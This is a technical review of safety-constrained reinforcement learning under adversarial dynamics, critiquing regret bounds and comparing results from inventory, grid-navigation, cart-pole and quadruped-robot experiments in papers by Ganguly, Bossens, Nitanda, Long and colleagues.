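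Ganguly and colleagues describe both totals as growing more slowly than T, so that the average per episode goes to zero. Their stated condition is that β^H√Γ must grow more slowly than √T. But because w appears in the regret bound, β^H√Γ actually has to grow more slowly than T^(1/2 − κ). The violation bound also hides a term in α, which grows as the model improves. This term is the overrun of order 1/w that a finite penalty leaves in every episode, and it adds up to T^(1 − κ). If β and Γ stayed constant, the best compromise would be κ = 1/4, with both totals growing as T^(3/4). Cutting the average overrun to a tenth would then take 10,000 times as many episodes.

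The factor C^H is a bigger obstacle to using these bounds in practice. C is at least 2 if the dynamics can carry a difference between two states forward without shrinking it, and C^H then exceeds 10^150 over 500 steps. The method builds on RH-UCRL, an earlier method without a constraint, which has the same exponential factor.

The proof assumes that the dynamics, policies, reward and cost all change smoothly, that the error bands contain the true dynamics with high probability, and that the program solves each max-min problem exactly. According to the paper, those problems are hard to solve directly, and the experiments instead train neural networks with gradient steps.

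On cart-pole, the adversary disturbed the speeds of the cart and the pole, cost was the distance from the centre, and the budget was 30. With w = 30, RHC-UCRL approached the maximum reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and stayed within the budget. RH-UCRL earned slightly less and was over budget from about episode 1,000 onwards, so staying near the centre evidently didn't conflict with balancing the pole. On a pendulum task with w = 50, RH-UCRL earned more reward but remained over budget, while RHC-UCRL stayed within it. Because RH-UCRL ignores cost, the comparison shows that a penalty is better than none, but not that a fixed penalty is better than a learned multiplier.

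### The claim to be first

In 2023, Bossens trained a neural network to choose harmful dynamics against a constrained agent, and in 2025 Bossens and Nitanda optimised the transition probabilities as an "adversarial minimiser" of the Lagrangian. Ganguly and colleagues cite neither paper, and this earlier work contradicts their claim, as worded, that theirs is the first study of safety-constrained reinforcement learning under explicit adversarial dynamics.

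Earlier methods fix the uncertainty set, but the adversary's choice from that set changes with the agent's policy. This weakens the distinction Ganguly and colleagues draw between a fixed set and a rival driver who reacts to the agent. If f is known and the adversary can choose any action in each state, its options form an s-rectangular set of dynamics. Their paper adds the combination of unknown dynamics, an adversary with its own actions, and bounds on regret and violation during learning.

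### Gradients near the budget

A large fixed penalty makes the agent's gradient change abruptly at the budget. For the warehouse robot on a dry floor, the slope of the penalized objective with respect to f, the probability of driving fast, is 10 below the budget and 10 − 6w above it. With a penalty weight of w = 30, the slope drops from 10 to −170. At a step size of 0.001, the agent raises f by 0.01 per round until the cost passes 10, lowers it by 0.17 in a single round, and then starts climbing again. The cost averages about 9.5, and the average reward is about 0.8 below the optimum. Reducing the step size until the backward step is only 0.01 would fix this, but the agent would then need about 570 rounds instead of 34 to climb from f = 0 to the budget.

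Noise makes the agent even more cautious. If each cost estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the penalty sometimes applies even when the true cost is within budget. The upward and downward pushes balance when one estimate in 18 exceeds the budget, at a true cost of about 8.4. At w = 300, they balance at about 7.5.

An adversary trained by gradient steps can get stuck when the cost is below the budget, because the penalty has no slope there. Suppose the warehouse adversary can blend the two faults, so that a share x of brake failure gives a reward of 20 + 25x and a cost of 5 + 11x. Until x reaches 5/11, the cost is within budget and more brake failure raises the agent's reward. An adversary that starts with the wheel fault alone (x = 0) therefore stays there however large w is, even though at w = 30 complete brake failure would lower the objective from 20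 to −135. A Lagrangian adversary with λ fixed at 3 would move towards complete brake failure from any starting blend.

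## Experiments comparing the adversaries

Bossens (2023, revised 2024) gives the fullest comparison of the three targets, testing six methods on three small tasks. Bossens and Nitanda (2025) used only adversaries that attack the agent's own objective and varied the rest of the training program.

### Six methods on three tasks

For each task, Bossens built the nominal model and the uncertainty set from data collected by an agent acting at random. He then trained 20 policies per method, each for 5,000 runs, and tested each policy 50 times in every version of the task with altered dynamics.

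The inventory task is the one Russel and colleagues used. A shop buys items at 2.49, sells them at 3.99 and pays 0.03 to store each one. The constraint cost is the number of items ordered beyond a purchasing limit, and the budget allows about one such item every ten steps. The test uses nine demand distributions.

The other two tasks are 5-by-5 grids, which the agent has to cross from corner to corner as fast as it can.

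- In navigation 1, six grey cells incur a cost of 1, the budget is 3, and moves succeed 80% of the time in the data. Test 1A changes the success rate, and test 1B adds random displacements to some moves.
- In navigation 2, seven grey cells incur a cost of 0.1, four red cells incur a cost of 1, the budget is 0.4, and every move in the data succeeds. Test 2A changes the success rate. Test 2B sets it to 50% and makes failed moves carry the agent in a harmful direction.

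The score is the penalised return, which is the reward minus 500 for every unit of cost above the budget. Bossens computes it without discounting and raises the budget to match. In the table, "sorted list" marks the methods that recompute the worst dynamics from a ranking of next states. Bold marks the best score in each test.

| Method | Inventory | Navigation 1A | Navigation 1B | Navigation 2A | Navigation 2B |
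|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned adversary, Lagrangian | −3,058.6 ± 1,341.6 | **−76.7 ± 20.2** | **−71.9 ± 18.9** | −48.1 ± 9.7 | −1,437.2 ± 107.4 |
| Sorted list, Lagrangian | **31.8 ± 26.3** | −190.5 ± 9.2 | −273.9 ± 81.7 | −316.8 ± 282.0 | −1,451.0 ± 221.9 |
| Sorted list, reward | −3,843.1 ± 1,567.9 | −4,825.8 ± 4,537.9 | −4,751.3 ± 3,965.5 | −275.7 ± 224.0 | −1,825.0 ± 391.8 |
| Sorted list, cost | −7,812.0 ± 2,148.4 | −200.0 ± 0.0 | −735.3 ± 312.2 | **−30.6 ± 8.1** | **−1,259.3 ± 101.2** |
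| Budget but no adversary | −3,977.0 ± 1,243.6 | −133.6 ± 20.2 | −123.5 ± 18.7 | −259.1 ± 218.3 | −1,681.6 ± 421.2 |
| No budget, no adversary | −28,092.3 ± 913.1 | −9,443.7 ± 6,307.1 | −8,686.0 ± 5,718.3 | −512.4 ± 299.0 | −2,395.5 ± 546.5 |

The three sorted-list methods differ only in their target, so comparing them isolates the target's effect. The reward target never performs best. The Lagrangian target performs far better than the other two in inventory, where the cost target does worst. The cost target performs best in navigation 2, which Bossens attributes to the costly cells there being harder to avoid than the goal is to find.

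The learned adversary and the first sorted-list method both attack the Lagrangian, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the adversary learns. The result again depends on the task. In inventory, agents trained against the learned adversary order roughly six items per run beyond an allowance of about nine and a half. In navigation 1, training against the learned adversary works better because those agents reach the goal. The sorted-list reward and cost methods differ from the learned adversary in both what they target and how they learn, so comparing either with it can't show which difference matters.

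The sorted-list cost method scores exactly −200 in navigation 1A, where runs last at most 200 steps. An agent that loses one point per step, never reaches the goal and never exceeds the budget would get the same score. In 1B the method's score falls to −735, so it must exceed the budget by at least 1.07 on average.

Training with a budget but no adversary comes second in both tests of navigation 1, ahead of all three sorted-list methods. The set-up helps it in two ways. The data already contain failed moves, so even an agent trained in ordinary conditions learns to keep some distance from the grey cells. According to Bossens's description, the non-robust methods also train on the true dynamics at the centre of the tests, whereas the robust methods use an estimate from 100 random runs.

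In navigation 2B every method is unsafe. The agent loses at most 100 points of reward per run, so even the best score, −1,259, implies an average overrun of at least 2.3, on a budget of only about 0.63 after adjusting for the lack of discounting. Much of this is due to the uncertainty set, which lets the adversary shift at most about 4 percentage points of probability, while the test makes half of all moves fail. No robust method trained on this set has a guarantee that covers the test dynamics.

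### How firm the rankings are

Bossens points out that the learned adversary is among the top two methods in every test. In inventory, though, it leads the third-placed method by 784 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 2,060. This assumes that the ± figures are standard errors over policies, as they are in the paper's plots. In navigation 1, its lead over training without an adversary is clearer, at about two standard errors in each test.

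Some of the averages may depend on a single policy. If 19 of 20 policies score the same and one fails, the failure lowers the average by exactly one standard error, however low the failed policy scores. The sorted-list reward method in navigation 1A fits this pattern. Its average of −4,826 and standard error of 4,538 would result from 19 policies scoring near −288 and one near −91,000. A policy can score that low by spending almost all of its 200 steps in grey cells.

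The same arithmetic changes the comparison in navigation 2A, where three of the methods with a budget have large standard errors. If one policy failed in each of those three groups, the other 19 would average about −35 for the sorted-list Lagrangian method, −52 for the sorted-list reward method and −41 for training with a budget but no adversary. Those scores are close to the −31 of the cost method and the −48 of the learned adversary. One failure in 20 matters to anyone deploying the result, but 20 policies are too few to compare failure rates, because a method that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of producing 20 good policies.

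The tests also change the policies. In training the agent samples its actions from its policy, but in the tests it always takes the most probable action. This can make a safe policy unsafe. In the two-state example, the robust optimum chooses a1 with probability 8/17, just under one half, so in such a test it would always choose a0 and exceed the budget under every model.

### Training curves

The sorted-list methods oscillated in navigation 1, while all the robust methods trained smoothly in navigation 2, which had a much smaller uncertainty set. The sorted-list methods also oscillated in inventory, where 100 runs of data gave radii of 0.3 to 0.9.

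Bossens attributes the smooth curves in navigation 2 to the tighter set and the shorter runs, which make it easier to start from the worst-case dynamics. That is plausible, but the two grids also differ in layout and costs, and Bossens did not vary the radius within one task.

Some of the roughness in the sorted-list curves may come from the measurement, because each curve shows the agent's performance under the dynamics its own adversary supplies at that moment. Testing saved policies in one fixed environment would show how much the policies themselves changed.

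### Training with and without the adversary

Bossens and Nitanda trained their mirror-descent agent with and without an adversary, and with two kinds of multiplier. The clipped multiplier is the usual one with an upper limit, and the augmented one also responds directly to the latest cost. They used three tasks:

- In cart-pole, the agent earns 1 for every step that the pole stays up, for at most 100 steps. The cart's average speed has to stay below 0.15.
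- In inventory, the agent trades a single good, under a constraint that favours small transactions and a positive stock.
- In 3-D inventory it trades three goods, with a separate constraint on each.

The tests move the uncertain parameters from their nominal values towards each corner of the uncertainty set. This set has 16 corners in cart-pole, 4 in inventory and 64 in 3-D inventory. At distortion level x, the parameters move a fraction x² of the way to the corner, with 11 levels between 0 and 1. If the levels are evenly spaced, the parameters move only 35% of the way on average.

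The score is again the penalised return, now with a weight of 50 in cart-pole and 500 in the inventory tasks. Each cell in the next table gives the average score over all test environments, followed by the score in the worst one. Both are measured after 200,000 training steps in cart-pole and 400,000 in the other tasks.

The last two columns differ in the schedule for α, the penalty on large policy changes. Only the restart schedule resets α after the adversary makes a large change. The multiplier has no schedule of its own in these experiments.

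| Task | Multiplier | No adversary | Adversary, linear | Adversary, restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | clipped | 36.1 / −17.8 | 38.6 / 16.1 | 37.3 / 12.3 |
| Cart-pole | augmented | 35.0 / −28.3 | 36.3 / 19.1 | 36.5 / 13.1 |
| Inventory | clipped | −838 / −939 | −838 / −939 | −933 / −1,118 |
| Inventory | augmented | −838 / −939 | −838 / −939 | −838 / −940 |
| 3-D inventory | clipped | −1,139 / −5,469 | −1,727 / −4,889 | −2,198 / −5,526 |
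| 3-D inventory | augmented | −1,146 / −4,664 | −1,294 / −3,591 | −928 / −3,118 |

The main results in the paper use restarts for the agents trained against an adversary. Without an adversary nothing can trigger a restart, so the linear column gives the fairer comparison. In that column, training against the adversary improves the worst score, the aim of robust training, in two of the three tasks. In cart-pole the worst score rises by 34 points with the clipped multiplier and 47 with the augmented one, while the average changes little. In 3-D inventory it rises by about 580 and 1,070 points, but the average falls.

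In the single-good task, the adversary makes no difference. Almost every method with a multiplier ends near −838, which corresponds to a reward of about 67 and a cost about 1.8 over budget. None of them satisfies the constraint, so this task provides little evidence about which method is safer.

Restarts lower the average in all three tasks with the clipped multiplier, but with the augmented multiplier they raise it in 3-D inventory from −1,294 to −928, the best result on that task. The paper's text describes the clipped version with an adversary as the best performer in inventory after 400,000 steps, but its table lists that version at −933, worse than most of the other methods with a multiplier.

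The choice of multiplier matters most in 3-D inventory when there is an adversary. The two kinds of multiplier have nearly the same average without an adversary, but the augmented multiplier is ahead by more than 400 points when there is one and the schedule is linear. A faster response to cost may help more when the adversary keeps changing the dynamics, although Bossens and Nitanda did not test this explanation.

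An adversary can also slow learning. After 16,000 steps in inventory, the agent with a clipped multiplier and no adversary averages −942, compared with −1,467 for the one trained against an adversary on the linear schedule. With restarts, the score improves to −1,083. With restarts and the augmented multiplier, it improves to −838, which most other methods need far more training to reach.

### The baselines and the price of the budget

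Bossens and Nitanda ran the same comparison with two other policy update methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is widely used, limits the size of each update. Wang and Petrik's Monte Carlo method estimates gradients from whole runs. All three methods use the same kind of adversary.

After 20,000 steps in cart-pole, the mirror-descent agent with a clipped multiplier and an adversary has an average score of 34.3. The corresponding PPO agent averages −39.4 and the Monte Carlo agent −287.7. After 200,000 steps, the averages are 37.3, 32.1 and 29.1 respectively. Mirror descent's main advantage in this task is therefore that it learns from fewer samples.

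The Monte Carlo agents have the highest worst scores at that point, 21.9 with the adversary and 21.6 without, so the adversary adds almost nothing with this update rule. For PPO after 20,000 steps, the adversary lowers the worst score from −229 to −388. The benefit of an adversary thus depends on how well the agent can learn against it.

The Monte Carlo agents hardly learn in 3-D inventory, where their average is still near −7,150 after 400,000 steps. They make one pass over each batch of data, while the mirror-descent agents make five, so the comparison also reflects how efficiently each method uses its samples.

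Keeping within the speed limit in cart-pole greatly reduces reward. At γ = 0.99, balancing the pole for all 100 steps gives a discounted reward of 63.4, and the best unconstrained agents come very close to that. The mirror-descent agent with a clipped multiplier, an adversary and restarts earns 39.5, equivalent to keeping the pole up for about 50 steps. An operator who needs a balanced pole might well consider this policy a failure, although its average penalised return is among the best.

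Without a budget, the adversary is trained only to lower the agent's reward. In 3-D inventory, training against it raised the mirror-descent agent's average reward from 86.5 to 95.7 and its worst reward from 24.0 to 36.2. These agents also violated the constraints more than any others, with an average penalised return of −27,679, because training neither rewarded the adversary for finding dynamics that led to violations nor penalised the agent for the violations.

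### A walking robot

*Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trains three players together on a simulated four-legged robot, which is a harder test because the robot has many joints. The agent controls the joints, a neural network called the disturber pushes the robot, and a multiplier enforces a limit on how much the pushes may harm performance.

The cost c at each step is the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot actually gets for following commands, staying level and keeping its height. The limit is η‖F‖, where ‖F‖ is the size of the force and η sets how much loss each unit of force may cause. In the sign convention used here, and leaving out one correction term, the players do the following:

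agent: maximise E[r] − λ E[c − η‖F‖]

disturber: maximise E[c − η‖F‖]

multiplier: λ ← λ + α E[c − η‖F‖]

Here r is the full reward, which also includes terms for smooth movement and the robot's physical limits, and α is the multiplier's step size. If η were 0.01 per newton, a push of 50 newtons would allow a loss of 0.5. The correction term relaxes the limit when the robot's state is improving and tightens it when the state is getting worse, because a robot that has just been pushed needs time to recover.

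The training has the same three players but only partly matches the game described here. The cost is lost task performance, so there is no separate harm, such as collisions or energy use, to trade against reward. The budget isn't fixed either. It grows when the disturber pushes harder, which discourages the disturber from using more force than it needs, much as the ratio in *Taming the Adversary* does.

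The disturber's objective also doesn't contain λ, so the disturber always looks for the forces that exceed the limit by the most, even when λ is zero. This avoids the problem in the warehouse example, where a falling λ made a Lagrangian adversary stop testing the brakes.

Long and colleagues trained with 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 5,000 rounds, with forces of up to 100 newtons. They also trained three variants: one with the disturber but no limit, one with the limit but random forces, and one with neither. They ran each policy 32 times on stairs, slopes and uneven ground, and reported the results mostly as curves showing how well the robot kept to its commanded speed.

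| Test | Forces | Result for the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous random pushes | up to 100 newtons | as good as random-force training on slopes, better on stairs and uneven ground |
| Sudden pushes | 150 newtons for half a second, every 4 seconds | tracks the command more precisely and recovers, especially on stairs and uneven ground |
| A new disturber trained against each finished policy | 500 rounds of training | withstands many attacks, while the other three policies fail at the first |

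The variant with a disturber but no limit failed immediately under random pushes on all three kinds of ground, so here the adversary helped only when combined with the multiplier. A likely reason, given in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, is that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy, and an adversary that is too strong can make the policy less robust.

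In a second experiment, the robot walked on its hind legs. The disturber applied forces of up to 50 newtons in training, and the tests applied sudden pushes of 100 to 150 newtons. The robot fell less often than one trained with random forces. Long and colleagues also ran the policies on real robots, which stayed up when people kicked or pulled them, but published no failure rates for these trials.

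*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) describes an earlier method with a similar structure. Its disturber also maximises cost minus a penalty on the force it applies, and its multiplier enforces a stability condition. The method is further from the game described here because its agent has no separate reward to maximise apart from a bonus for randomness.

### How far the tests reach

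Most of these tasks are small. The grids have 25 cells, and the learned adversary in cart-pole has four parameters. For a fixed policy on a 25-cell grid with a rectangular uncertainty set, dynamic programming can compute the highest cost exactly. The experiments do not compute it, although it would show whether a policy stays within the budget under every model, which a sample of test environments cannot show.

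The studies also trained few policies per method, 20 in the first and 10 in the second. Bossens and Nitanda's standard errors measure variation between test environments, not between policies. They average the ten policies' scores in each environment and report the lowest average as the worst score, so one dangerous policy can go unnoticed if the other nine do well.

The test disturbances are similar in kind to those used in training. Bossens and Nitanda vary the same parameters that their adversary controls and stay within the uncertainty set. They caution that their tests may miss the worst case within it. Long and colleagues ran a stricter test by retraining the disturber against each finished policy, but the new disturber still applies the same kind of force.

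*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) shows how much the permitted disturbances can matter. An attacker that could push a simulated four-legged robot sideways in only one direction made it fall. After the controller was trained further against this attacker, a new attacker that could push in both directions defeated it.
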